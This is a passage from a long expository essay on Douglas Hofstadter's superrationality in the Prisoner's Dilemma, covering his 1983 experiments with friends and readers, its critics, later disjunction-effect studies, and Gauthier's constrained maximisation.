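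Hofstadter mainly compares reasoning to division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. He argued that valid reasoning is as universal as arithmetic, since an argument that compels one rational thinker must compel them all, or conclusions would be matters of taste. A player who sees this knows that all rational players will cooperate or all will defect, and only has to ask which is better for a single player.

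The comparison also covers the case in which the others have already decided. If their answers to the division are in sealed envelopes and you correct your own from 49 to 39, you now expect to find 39 in the other envelopes, though you know your correction didn't change them. Hofstadter held that the same goes for envelopes containing C for "cooperate" or D for "defect". Whichever answer sound reasoning leads you to, it has already led the other players to the same one, so you should expect to find it in every envelope.

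A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still defect. If you are convinced that nineteen envelopes contain a C, sending in a D earns you $95 (19 × $5) instead of $57. Hofstadter answered with a story about two concerts on the same evening. You and Jane have almost the same taste in music. You can't miss the first concert, but you wish Jane would go to the second and tell you about it, since hearing it through her ears would be almost as good as going. But the more alike you are, the surer you can be that she will choose the first concert too. In the same way, if the others are so like you that you can count on them to cooperate, you can't be the only one who defects.

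Hofstadter was uneasy about the word "choice" for this reason. Children don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is, and he thought his letter had left just as little room for choosing. He preferred to say that if reasoning guides you to cooperate, it will guide everyone who reasons as you do to do the same.

The comparison with arithmetic gives good support to the claim that the players will agree, but weaker support to Hofstadter's way of finding the answer they will agree on. Suppose a sponsor promised every child $57 if they all wrote 49 and $19 if they all wrote 39. The answer to the division problem would still be 39, and a child who wrote 49 for the money would have stopped doing arithmetic. Hofstadter could reply that his players have a practical problem, so the payoffs are part of it, just as the digits are part of the division problem. That seems right, but a practical problem needs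 its own rule for getting from payoffs to an answer. Dominance is one candidate, and choosing the best outcome in which everyone acts alike is another. The division example doesn't show which is correct.

The argument requires more than ordinary rationality, because each player must also depend on the others to be rational, on their depending on everyone to be rational, and so on. Hofstadter called such reasoners superrational. He defined them recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. The players don't have to work through each level of this regress. They only need to see that their situation is symmetric, so reason leads them all to the same choice. Each player can therefore know what the others will do without simulating any of them.

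In his column of September 1983, Hofstadter extended the idea from ideal reasoners to typical people. His example was a gas shortage in which the authorities ask every household to turn the heating down and nobody checks who complies. Hofstadter argued that anyone tempted to ignore the request because one thermostat makes no difference should expect a great many others to be tempted by the same excuse, and to give in to it as well. This argument is weaker than the one about arithmetic, since typical people differ in how they decide. In the replies to Hofstadter's own letter, fourteen people defected and six cooperated, so a single reply was an unreliable guide to the rest.

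### When the shared answer is a roll of the dice

A superrational player might do better by leaving the decision partly to chance. Let each player cooperate with probability p, with the same p for both, and let each roll their own die. With the usual points, a player gets 3 when both cooperate, 5 when only the other does, and 1 when both defect, so the expected pay is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

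The expected payoff rises steadily from p = 0 to p = 1, so Hofstadter concluded that certain cooperation is best. But this result depends on the size of the payoffs. In a postscript to his letter, he asked his friends about a table with a much stronger incentive to defect, and in the column he left readers to work out whether dice would help there. If a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 5, for example, the expected payoff becomes 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest when p is 2/3.

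| Probability of cooperating | Expected pay, temptation of 5 | Expected pay, temptation of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 2.56 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general condition for a symmetric dilemma. No shared probability of cooperating does better than full cooperation as long as the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. Here the condition fails, because that average is 5 and mutual cooperation yields only 3.

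In the game with the higher temptation, superrational players follow the same rule but may end up doing different things. When each cooperates with probability p = 2/3, both cooperate four times in nine and both defect once in nine. In the other four cases, one player gets 10 points and the other gets nothing. They would do better by flipping a single coin to decide which of them defects, since each would then average 5 points. Isolated players have no common coin, so they must roll separate dice, and each averages 1.33 points less. So in some games superrational players miss the best deal because they can't communicate.

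The players in Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma" need dice. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion dollars to the one who sends him a telegram. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets the money, but if more arrive, nobody does. The players don't know who the others are, may not look for them, and may not share the prize afterwards. If all twenty reasoned to the same choice, whether to send a telegram or to hold back, nobody would win.

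Suppose instead that each of N players sends a telegram with probability p. The chance that exactly one does so is

N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

which is highest when p is 1/N. Each of the twenty should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. The chance that somebody wins is then about 37.7 per cent, and it approaches 1/e, or 36.8 per cent, as the number of players grows. Each player has a chance of about 1.9 per cent. That may seem small, but if each sent a telegram on the toss of a coin, the chance that anyone at all would win would be about 1 in 50,000.

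The plan requires nineteen people, on average, to give up a billion dollars because of a die. A player with a bad roll may well ask why he shouldn't send a telegram anyway. If the other nineteen obey their dice, they will all stay out 37.7 per cent of the time, so cheating would give him that chance of winning instead of none. Hofstadter answered that a player who ignores the die never decided to abide by it, since actions reveal what someone has decided. For people with less will-power, he imagined a button that rolls the die and immediately sends the name or doesn't, depending on the result. A superrational player has a further reason not to cheat. If a bad roll were a good reason to cheat, all the other losers would have the same reason, and about twenty telegrams would arrive. This argument won't persuade someone who regards the other players' telegrams as fixed. The players face the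 same temptation as any isolated trader whose partner has already committed.

### Reverberant doubt

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician, insisted on defecting and invented a game to show why. Twenty people from your high-school class sit in separate cubicles, each in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it was obvious that one should refrain, but Wolf said he would push without hesitation.

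Thinking about Wolf's answer led Hofstadter to what he called "reverberant doubt". You start out sure that everyone should refrain. Then you realise that one of the twenty might waver, which makes you waver very slightly. But if you are wavering, the others probably are too, which is much worse than one person wavering, so you waver more. Eventually you push, and so does everybody else. Clever people might go through this faster than slow ones, because they see the danger sooner.

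The slide does not seem inevitable. Refraining is worth $1,000 times the probability that all nineteen others refrain. If each of them has a 1 per cent chance of pushing, that probability is about 0.83, and refraining is worth about $826, compared with a guaranteed $100 for pushing. Pushing is the better choice only when each of the others has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pushing. A small doubt is therefore no reason to push, and if everyone works this out, the doubt has no reason to grow. The slide could start if people fear that others will push on smaller doubts than the calculation justifies.

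Hofstadter noticed that this game differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people defect in the hope of exploiting someone who cooperates. In Wolf's game nobody gains by being the only one to push, and people push because they are afraid that someone else will. Game theorists call the two-player version a Stag Hunt. Pushing is not a dominant strategy there, and refraining together is an equilibrium, but cooperation can still collapse if the players lack confidence in one another. The same can happen to superrational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the usual points, they need to be more than 71.4 per cent sure that the other player will choose as they do, so moderate doubts about whether that player accepts Hofstadter's argument are enough to make cooperating a bad bet.

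In a grimmer version, each of the twenty faces a revolver. A player who pushes has a 1 in 10 chance of dying, while each of N people who refrain has a 1 in N² chance. If all twenty refrain, each has a 1 in 400 chance of dying. Refraining is safer than pushing once four people do it, since the risk is then 1 in 16, so you need to trust only three of the other nineteen. Reverberant doubt is less of a threat here than in a game that a single defector can ruin, because refraining can be safer even if most people push.

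### Would the other player still match if you defected?

The economist Ken Binmore called the symmetry argument "the fallacy of the twins", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to his 1994 book for an extended rebuttal. He objected that although two rational players in the same position *will* choose alike, it doesn't follow that if one *were* to choose differently, the other would too. To decide what to do, a player has to consider what would happen if he defected, and Binmore saw no reason to think that the other player's move would change.

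Haji (1989), in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, made independence part of the definition of the game. In a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would make the same choice whatever the other chose. Haji argued that without this condition, confessing would no longer be the rational choice for each prisoner. On this definition, the symmetry argument does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players' choices are independent, each should confess, and if they are not, the players are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

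A defender of the symmetry argument can concede that the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma and lose very little. The players still have the same options and payoffs, and they still have to decide what to do. Haji's own example of dependent choices is one prisoner forcing the other to stay silent, which is a causal influence. Players who merely reason alike have no such influence on each other. If we say that they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma either, we have only redescribed people who cannot affect each other but have reason to cooperate.

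Collins puts the objection differently. Andrea, one of his prisoners, has reasoned that she and her accomplice Bryan will both stay silent. She should now notice that confessing would save her a year in prison, so her decision to stay silent is unstable. Hofstadter's story of the concerts contains the reply. Bryan can notice whatever Andrea notices, so if her second thoughts were rational, he would have them too and they would both serve five years. Collins answers that the choices are causally independent, so nothing about Andrea's choice makes Bryan's the same.

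Hofstadter and his critics disagree partly because they consider different causes of defection. If Andrea confessed for a reason unrelated to the merits of confessing, such as a slip of the tongue, Bryan would still stay silent, as Binmore and Collins assume. If she confessed because it was the rational thing to do, it would be rational for Bryan too. Hofstadter considers only this second case. His assumption suits agents who act only on reasoning much better than it suits human beings. Even for ideal reasoners it is an extra premise, which doesn't follow from the shared rationality in the first steps of the argument.

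Some people reject the conclusion even when the other player is an exact copy of them. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect against his twin or his clone, although he wavered about his mirror image. Actual twins are more likely than strangers to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but apparently nobody has suggested that the symmetry argument is the reason.

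### Alike in what respect?

The philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green, who wrote about symmetry arguments in 1997 and 1999, are among those who use the term "identicality assumption" for the premise that the players are identical in some sense. This premise is a weak point in the argument, because two players with the same payoffs and equal rationality may not be identical in the sense the argument needs.

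If one rational player starts out thinking that most rational players accept the symmetry argument, and another starts out thinking that hardly any do, both can reason correctly and reach different decisions. The problem then has no single rational answer for everyone, and the third step fails. Hofstadter ruled this out by insisting that a valid argument must compel everybody. But an argument compels only those who accept its premises, and the premises here include opinions about other people.

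An advocate can reply by narrowing the claim to perfect copies, which start from the same opinions and process them in the same way, so whatever one concludes, the other does too. Someone who is convinced of facing a copy, and who believes that the copy would still match them if they decided differently, maximises expected points by cooperating. A critic must then show that this belief is irrational, which is harder than showing that defecting dominates. This defence saves the argument for copies, but the argument loses its original appeal because rationality alone is no longer enough to justify cooperating.

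### Had dominance already removed cooperation?

In May 2006, the programmer Hal Finney posted a logical rebuttal, *Superrationality* (Finney, 2006), to the Extropians' mailing list. Writing from memory of the book, he accepted that rational players will do the same thing, but pointed out that they also do the same thing if both defect. The symmetry argument assumes that rational players can still choose either option. Finney argued that rational players eliminate dominated options, including cooperation, so both defect.

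The result depends on whether one applies dominance or symmetry first. If the players first eliminate the dominated option, cooperation, only defection remains, and symmetry makes no difference. If they first eliminate the outcomes in which their choices differ, which symmetry makes impossible, only 3 points each and 1 point each remain. Dominance reasoning then no longer applies, because it compares 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, and the 5 and the 0 belong to eliminated outcomes. Finney gave no reason for applying dominance first, and Hofstadter gave none for starting with symmetry.

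Finney also worried that giving up the elimination of dominated options would undermine the rest of game theory. Later work has shown that something useful would remain. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) describes a more cautious principle that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed in 2013. It eliminates an option only if the best it could bring is worse than the worst some other option could bring. This rule is safe however the players' choices depend on each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can bring 3 points and defecting can bring as little as 1, so cooperation survives.

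Finney put less weight on his logical rebuttal than on Hofstadter's failure to convince his own friends and the fact that, after twenty years, no expert was using superrationality to analyse games. This is reasonable evidence for someone with no settled view of the argument. But it is weaker than Finney supposed, because philosophers' disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about the same issue, and the opinions Nozick heard on that problem were almost evenly split. Economists who define rational choice partly by dominance were also unlikely to adopt an idea that violates their definition, whatever its merits.

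### Civilisations that accept the argument and civilisations that don't

In his 1985 postscripts, Hofstadter wondered whether his conviction was self-supporting. He compared it to the sentence "This sentence is true", which can consistently be taken as either true or false. If everyone in a group thinks cooperating is rational, they cooperate, and each sees the others do what he expected. A group that thinks the opposite finds its view confirmed too. He suggested that the logic humans have developed so far may be unable to decide the matter, and that one could perhaps add an answer as a new axiom, as geometers may add or deny the parallel postulate.

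Hofstadter then proposed that natural selection might settle the question. He imagined many civilisations in the galaxy facing arms races and exhausted resources. In "Type I" societies, people believe it is rational to cooperate in a single game, without coercion, when they face members of Type I societies. People in "Type II" societies reject this, whoever they face. Hofstadter guessed that Type I societies tend to survive and Type II societies to perish, so that belief in superrationality would spread. He was answering the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who had argued that conscience eliminates itself because people who have few children for the common good leave fewer descendants than others.

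Even if the guess is right, it shows only that the belief is useful. A causal decision theorist can grant that, as some do for a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The guess also requires selection among societies to be stronger than selection within them. A lone defector in a Type I society does better than his neighbours, and Hofstadter didn't explain why defectors wouldn't multiply before the society enjoyed its advantage. He admitted that selection among societies might take a long time.

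By definition, members of a Type I society cooperate with those who hold the same belief and owe nothing to anyone else. The symmetry argument itself lacks this condition, but acausal trade has a similar one, since each party gives only because the other would. Hofstadter didn't explain how members would recognise each other, or ask whether two such civilisations might do each other favours across the galaxy.

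### Games that are not symmetric

Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. According to the LessWrong entry on the subject, the principle one can infer from his examples covers only symmetric games. Fourny states that principle formally. In a payoff table with the same list of options along the side and the top, the diagonal cells are those where the players choose alike, and the solution is the diagonal cell with the highest payoff. In the game of chicken, for instance, where two drivers head toward each other, both should swerve.

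Without symmetry there may be no such diagonal. Even when there is one, players who reason alike may not act alike. Suppose one player has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the other has the payoffs from Badici's case, in which mutual cooperation brings only $100 more than mutual defection. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, which depends only on how each player's own payoffs are ordered. If both put the probability of a match at 0.8, the evidential formula tells the first player to cooperate, since the threshold is 0.714, and the second to defect, since the threshold is 0.9545. They reason identically but act differently, so their estimate of 0.8 was wrong.

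Halpern and Pass's approach is broader, because it applies to any game whose payoffs fit in a table. They assume that the players are rational, that they would still believe each other rational if one of them switched options, and that the opponent might respond to the switch. From these assumptions they derive their cautious rule for eliminating options. They also require a reasonable outcome to give each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. Fourny proves that Hofstadter's solution meets both tests in every symmetric game.

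Halpern and Pass's theory, however, permits the trade without recommending it. The bell-lover can guarantee itself 10 bells by keeping its effort. The requirement excludes outcomes in which only one side gives, since the giver would end up with nothing. But it allows both the outcome in which each side keeps and gets 10 and the one in which each gives and gets 100. The rule for eliminating options doesn't settle the choice either, because giving may bring 100 and keeping may bring as little as 10.

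Jean-Pierre Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that, for games in which players take turns, one could define a solution in which each move depends on a correct prediction of that move. Fourny and colleagues published a proof in 2014 and called the solution a perfect prediction equilibrium. It always exists and is unique, and no other outcome would benefit one player without harming another. It doesn't require players to be in mirror-image positions, but it assumes perfect foresight instead of similarity.

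Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013) built a model for games such as voting, contributing to public goods and competition between a few large firms. Players in the model treat their own actions as evidence about what like-minded people will do. The model is meant to explain how people behave when they don't know what others will do. Dhami and al-Nowaihi regard the players' reasoning as a heuristic or bias by the standards of ordinary game theory, and their model doesn't support the claim that it is correct.

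### What an exchange would need

Rapoport, Davis and Hofstadter proposed a reason why the choices of any two good reasoners might depend on each other, however far apart they are. With Hofstadter's recursive definition of superrationality, the reasoners don't have to simulate each other endlessly. His sealed envelopes also show that the argument is the same whether or not the other players have already acted. Like Lewis, however, all three worked with players who have the same kind of goal and are in symmetric positions.

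Symmetry even determines the terms of exchange, as long as the two positions are mirror images. If the bell-lover and the statue-lover can each give any fraction of a year's work, and each expects the other to give the same fraction, both do best by giving the whole year. But suppose the bell-lover can make only 40 statues a year for its partner instead of 100. If both give a full year, the result is 100 bells and 40 statues. If the statue-lover gives only half a year, the result is 50 bells and 45 statues. Either deal is far better for both than the 10 bells and 10 statues they would have without trading, but the bell-lover prefers the first and the statue-lover prefers the second. The two no longer have a single "same" choice to make, and superrationality provides no way to choose between the deals.

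As with Lewis's replicas, it is also unclear what counts as "doing the same" when the goals differ. One of Hofstadter's postscripts touches on this through Copycat, his study of analogy. In its standard puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change xyz in the same way. The last letter can't be replaced by its successor, because nothing comes after z. Hofstadter and the physicist Victor Weisskopf settled on wyz, which replaces the first letter by its predecessor and so makes the same change in mirror image. Weisskopf remarked that the world's leaders fail to see this kind of symmetry, in which the United States is to the Soviet Union what the Soviet Union is to the United States. The bell-lover and the statue-lover would need to see it too, and each would have to expect the other to draw the same correspondence between their gifts. Hofstadter did not apply the idea to his dilemmas,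 where every player had the same two letters to choose from.

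## Hofstadter's two tests of superrationality

Hofstadter's argument recommends cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also implies a prediction. If good reasoners must reach the same answer, and that answer is to cooperate, then most bright people who think hard about the dilemma will cooperate. Hofstadter tested this prediction on twenty friends and then on the readers of *Scientific American*, and described both trials in his 1983 columns.

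### Twenty friends and one letter

Hofstadter sent the friends identical letters by special delivery. Each was to telephone the same day with a C or a D, which would count as that person's move against each of the nineteen others. The magazine paid the usual payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Hofstadter forbade the players to consult anyone or to count on sharing the money later, and asked them to try to earn as much as possible rather than more than the others. He also asked for their reasons.

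Each of the fourteen defectors got $43, which was $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors. Each cooperator got $15, which was $3 from each of the other five. If everyone had cooperated, each would have got $57.

Most of the defectors Hofstadter quotes relied on dominance. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons when you know that one always pays more, and Dorothy Denning said much the same. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, who had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game repeats, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner thought that defecting would maximise his money and cooperating would maximise his satisfaction. Trying to guess what others would guess reminded him of Newcomb's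 problem, and he reluctantly defected.

Apparently nobody cooperated on superrational grounds, since Hofstadter complained that the Cs he received came "for the wrong reasons". The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would be happier with $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin. Hofstadter does not say why the other three cooperated, including Peter Denning, Dorothy's husband, whom he had expected to defect.

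Scott Buresh came closest to the argument but still defected. He assumed that everyone had the same thoughts as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then worked out that against six or seven cooperators, defecting would earn about three times as much as cooperating. His forecast was close, since six of the twenty did cooperate. But he based it only on his own wavering, and did not assume that the others would also make the calculation that led him to defect. If they had all made it, everyone would have defected and he would have received $19.

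Hofstadter's friends lacked some of the information that the symmetry argument requires. He had told them that they were all very bright, but he had not told them that they were all rational, that they should decide by reason alone, or that everyone knew this. He later wrote a paragraph saying so and wished he had put it in the letter. He had also pointed out in the letter that defectors do better than cooperators however many there are of each, and that every player must be hoping to be the only defector, who would collect $95. His friends were therefore thinking about dominance before they began to reason for themselves.

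The missing paragraph might not have changed many answers. When Hofstadter explained his argument afterwards, his friends granted it some validity but still felt it was wrong. Finney, who had read the column years before, recalled that many of them agreed with every step but the last, and then said that since the other player would cooperate, they should defect and do really well.

Hofstadter found a kind of similarity among his friends. Five of the first seven replies he describes are defections, and the same proportion of twenty is about fourteen, the actual number. He compared this with the way television networks forecast elections from a few early towns. The agreement is less impressive because he already knew the total when he wrote the column. The similarity is also the wrong kind for his argument, because players could learn almost nothing about anyone else's choice from their own.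 A friend who cooperated had five cooperators among the other nineteen players, and one who defected had six.

### The Luring Lottery

In the June column, Hofstadter also invited anyone to enter a "Luring Lottery". Each entrant sent a postcard requesting a whole number of entries, and their chance of winning was proportional to that number. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, so a sole entrant who asked for one entry would win the full million.

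The superrational strategy is to roll a die, as in the Platonia dilemma, and enter once if one particular face comes up. Hofstadter estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully enough to be players. In the Platonia dilemma each of them would need a 10,000-sided die. But a second entry in the lottery only halves the prize, so the players can afford a slightly higher chance of entering. If each of n players enters with probability p, the number of entries follows roughly a Poisson distribution with mean m = n × p, and the expected prize is

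$1,000,000 × Σ e^(−m) × m^k / (k! × k)

where the sum runs over every possible number of entries k from 1 upwards. This is highest when m is about 1.5, which for 10,000 players means a die with about 6,667 faces.

| Faces on the die | Chance that nobody enters | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4% | $380,000 |
| 6,667 | 22% | $517,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | $485,000 |
| 20,000 | 61% | $346,000 |

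If everyone had used the best die, Hofstadter would probably have received one or two postcards, but more than 2,000 arrived. He published part of the count, and this table combines some of his rows:

| Entries requested | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,133 |
| 2 to 9 | 82 |
| 10, 100 or 1,000 | 156 |
| A million or a billion | 44 |
| A googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) | 9 |
| A googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros) | 14 |

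The requests for a single entry would alone have reduced the prize to about $880. Other people covered their postcards with nines or factorial signs, or defined numbers so large that Hofstadter could not tell who had sent the largest. The prize was effectively zero. He had expected this, which was one reason he felt sure the magazine's money was safe.

Many who sent a 1 congratulated themselves on cooperating, but Hofstadter thought the real cooperators were the readers who had rolled a die and almost certainly sent nothing. A few readers wrote to tell him they had rolled a die.

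Finney, who rejected the argument in 2006, had acted on it at the time of the contest. He guessed that about 100,000 people would take part, made up a five-digit number, opened a book of random numbers, closed his eyes and put his finger on the page. He would have entered once if the digits had matched, but they did not, so he stayed out. He misremembered some details of the contest, placing it in the 1970s and thinking that the largest number would win, but his account shows that at least one reader carried out the superrational strategy.

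Players who reason alike still need to agree about the facts, and isolated players cannot compare their estimates. Hofstadter's calculation hides this difficulty. Finney and Hofstadter both reasoned superrationally about the same lottery, but Finney arrived at a 100,000-sided die and Hofstadter at a 6,667-sided one, mostly because they had different estimates of the number of players. If all of Hofstadter's 10,000 readers had used Finney's die, there would have been about a 90 per cent chance that nobody entered, and the expected prize would have been only about $93,000.

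The lottery is also a poor measure of how many readers were superrational. The ones who obeyed their dice left no more trace than people who never read the column. Nor do the huge numbers look like ordinary selfishness. If everyone else's entries add up to M, a player who asks for x entries can expect to win

$1,000,000 × x / (x + M)²

which is highest when x equals M. Someone who expected 10,000 entries from other people and cared only about money should have written 10,000, for an expected $25. Writing a googolplex was worth practically nothing to anyone. The people who did it presumably wanted to win the contest or to have some fun, and neither motive is the one that Hofstadter's argument is about.

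### Cooperating only when the other's move is unknown

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, studied a simpler question under controlled conditions: how people play a Prisoner's Dilemma when they know the other player's move and when they don't. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* describes the procedure. Participants played a series of single games, each against a different opponent. In some games they learned that chance had put them in a "bonus group", whose members could see the opponent's move before choosing their own. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) gives the rates of cooperation:

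| What the player knew | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% |

If the players who did not know the other player's move had thought cooperation and defection equally likely, and had responded to each as informed players did, only about 10 per cent would have cooperated. The result conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", which holds that someone who would choose an option whether or not an event happened should also choose it without knowing whether it happened. Most players defected when they knew the other player had cooperated and when they knew the other player had defected, yet many of them cooperated when they did not know.

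Shafir and Tversky concluded that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. They also introduced the term "quasi-magical thinking" for acting as if one could influence an outcome without believing that one can. Someone who blows on a die is thinking magically if he believes this will change the roll, and quasi-magically if he knows it won't. Similarly, a player may cooperate as if that could make the other player cooperate, but deny having this power if asked. Shafir and Tversky interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem in similar terms.

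But a consistent evidential reasoner with a similar partner would produce the same pattern. Once you know the other player's move, your own choice is no longer evidence about it, so you should defect. While you don't know it, your choice is evidence, and cooperating is better if a match is likely enough. Such a player can deny that the sure-thing principle applies, because the probability of the other player's move depends on the choice. The players may therefore have had a coherent reason to cooperate only when they did not know the move, but we cannot tell from the cooperation rates whether any of them had such a reason.

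Asking players what they expect does not settle this either. According to *Isn't everyone like me?*, studies in the 1970s found that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma tend to attribute their own move to others. Robyn Dawes and colleagues suggested that the players may really think others are like them, or may be justifying a choice they have already made. A player who has decided to defect has a motive for saying that everyone else will too. Some players may also care about the other person's payoff. Someone who would rather both players get $50 than take $60 and leave the other with nothing can cooperate without believing that the two choices are connected.

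Later experiments have found the same effect, but less consistently and usually on a smaller scale. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven. In four, players defected less when they didn't know the other player's move than when they did, whichever move it was. The largest gap was 14 percentage points, compared with 21 in Shafir and Tversky's experiment. In two others, the defection rate when the move was unknown fell between the rates for the two known moves, as the sure-thing principle requires, and in one it equalled the lower of those rates.

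In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 72 students play 150 games each against opponents they did not know were fictitious. The students cooperated 20 per cent of the time with known defectors, 30 per cent with known cooperators and 36 per cent when they did not know the opponent's choice. The effect was clear, but they cooperated only 6 points more often when they did not know the choice than with known cooperators. The researchers excluded another 19 students, some because their answers were abnormally consistent, which may have removed people who always defect.

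Xin and colleagues used the students' choices and response times to separate their initial leaning towards one option from the strength of their deliberation. When the students did not know the other's move, deliberation pushed them less strongly towards defecting. Their initial leaning towards cooperating was stronger than with a known defector and about as strong as with a known cooperator. Students who scored higher on a separate test of concern for others cooperated more in all three conditions. Goodwill and weaker deliberation could therefore explain the effect without any belief that the players' choices are linked.

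Some researchers doubt that the players violated any principle. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) describes an objection by Gelastopoulos and Le Mens to the usual comparison, which treats someone who has been told that the other player cooperated as equivalent to someone who expects it. People may respond differently in these two situations, and if they do, the cooperation rate when the other player's move is unknown need not lie between the rates when it is known.

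*Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) identifies which patterns of play in Prisoner's Dilemmas are consistent with players who act as if their expectations of others change with their own choices. Its theorem lets researchers estimate the strength of this tendency from behaviour. Even if the model fit well, the players' reasons would remain uncertain, because people could act this way after reasoning like Hofstadter or after hardly reasoning at all.

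### How many players have to accept the argument

Experiments like these show how people reason, but they cannot show whether the superrational argument is valid. Shafir and Tversky also discuss Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most people choose wrongly, and logicians have not revised the rules of inference as a result. Hofstadter's friends could have been mistaken in the same way.

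The results do matter for the premise that the other players will follow the same reasoning. Someone who accepts the argument should still defect if too few others accept it. Suppose a fraction f of the players accept it and so choose as you do, while everyone else defects. With the usual points, cooperating gets you 3f on average, while defecting gets you 1, because the others who accept the argument defect too. Cooperating is therefore better only if more than a third of the players accept the argument. Even if the 37 per cent who cooperated in Shafir and Tversky's experiment had all been superrational, cooperating would have got each of them only 1.11 points on average, compared with 1 for defecting.

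Players who cooperate for reasons other than superrationality raise the threshold, because they reward defectors. In Hofstadter's group, a superrational player facing six such cooperators and thirteen other people would have earned $43 by defecting. Cooperating would have earned more only if at least nine of the thirteen also accepted the argument, and judging by the reasons the friends gave, none of them did.

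Two agents who hope to trade without contact face the same question about each other. If the statue-lover gives only when it reasons as the bell-lover does, then under the evidential formula the bell-lover should give if the probability that they reason alike is more than 0.1. A large enough gain can therefore make up for a low probability, but the bell-lover still needs some grounds for estimating it, and Hofstadter's friends had only his assurance that they were all about equally bright.

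## Agents and programs that cooperate when they recognise each other

Hofstadter's friends had only his word that the other players thought as they did. A player who can see what the other is like can cooperate with suitable partners and defect against everyone else. Writers in the 1980s developed this idea in two ways. The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) asked what sort of person it is advantageous to be when others can partly tell what sort of person you are. The economist Preston McAfee and, separately, J. V. Howard replaced the players with computer programs that read each other's text.

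### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier took up an old problem about keeping agreements. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes has a "Foole" ask why anyone should keep a bargain when breaking it would benefit them more. David Hume's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns two neighbouring farmers. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow, so we would both gain by working together on both days. But once I have helped you, you gain nothing more by helping me. I foresee this, so I don't help you, and we both lose our harvests.

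Evidential reasoning doesn't get the farmers to help each other, because the second farmer will already know whether the first helped when she chooses, so her choice will no longer be evidence about his. They need the second farmer to be someone who will do her part even after the first has done his.

Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser rather than a straightforward one. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever brings him the most utility. A constrained maximiser will follow a joint plan, even where she could gain by departing from it, if it meets two conditions. First, she must do better if everyone follows the plan than if everyone goes their own way, and come close to what a fair bargain would give her. Second, given the people she is actually dealing with, she must expect to do better by following the plan than if everyone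 went their own way. She defects against someone she knows to be a straightforward maximiser, because she expects to gain nothing by cooperating.

Unlike Hofstadter, Gauthier also had a rule for what counts as fair. Each party has a largest gain it could make without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. Its "relative concession" is the fraction of that gain it gives up, and the fair deal is the one that makes the larger of the two concessions as small as possible.

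Gauthier's rule gives a definite answer when the bell-lover can make only 40 statues a year for its partner instead of 100. Without a deal, there are 10 bells and 10 statues. The best deal for the bell-lover produces 107.5 bells and 10 statues, a gain of 97.5 bells. The best deal for the statue-lover produces 49 statues and 10 bells, a gain of 39 statues. Under the rule, the bell-lover should spend its whole year making statues and the statue-lover should spend 88 per cent of its year making bells. This produces 88 bells and 41.2 statues, so each gets 80 per cent of its largest possible gain.

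Two isolated agents could both work this out if each knew what the other could make and both used the same rule. The mathematician John Nash had proposed maximising the product of the two gains. Under that rule, both agents give the whole year, for 100 bells and 40 statues.

Read literally, the two conditions also don't require the partner to carry out all of the fair plan. If the statue-lover gave a fifth of a year instead of 88 per cent, the bell-lover would still get 20 bells instead of 10, so its second condition would hold. A partner who understood this could give just enough to keep the bell-lover cooperating.

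### How well people have to read each other

If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another, and nobody could exploit them. Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier called them translucent instead of transparent. His argument for the translucent case depends on three quantities. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one, cooperates, and is exploited.

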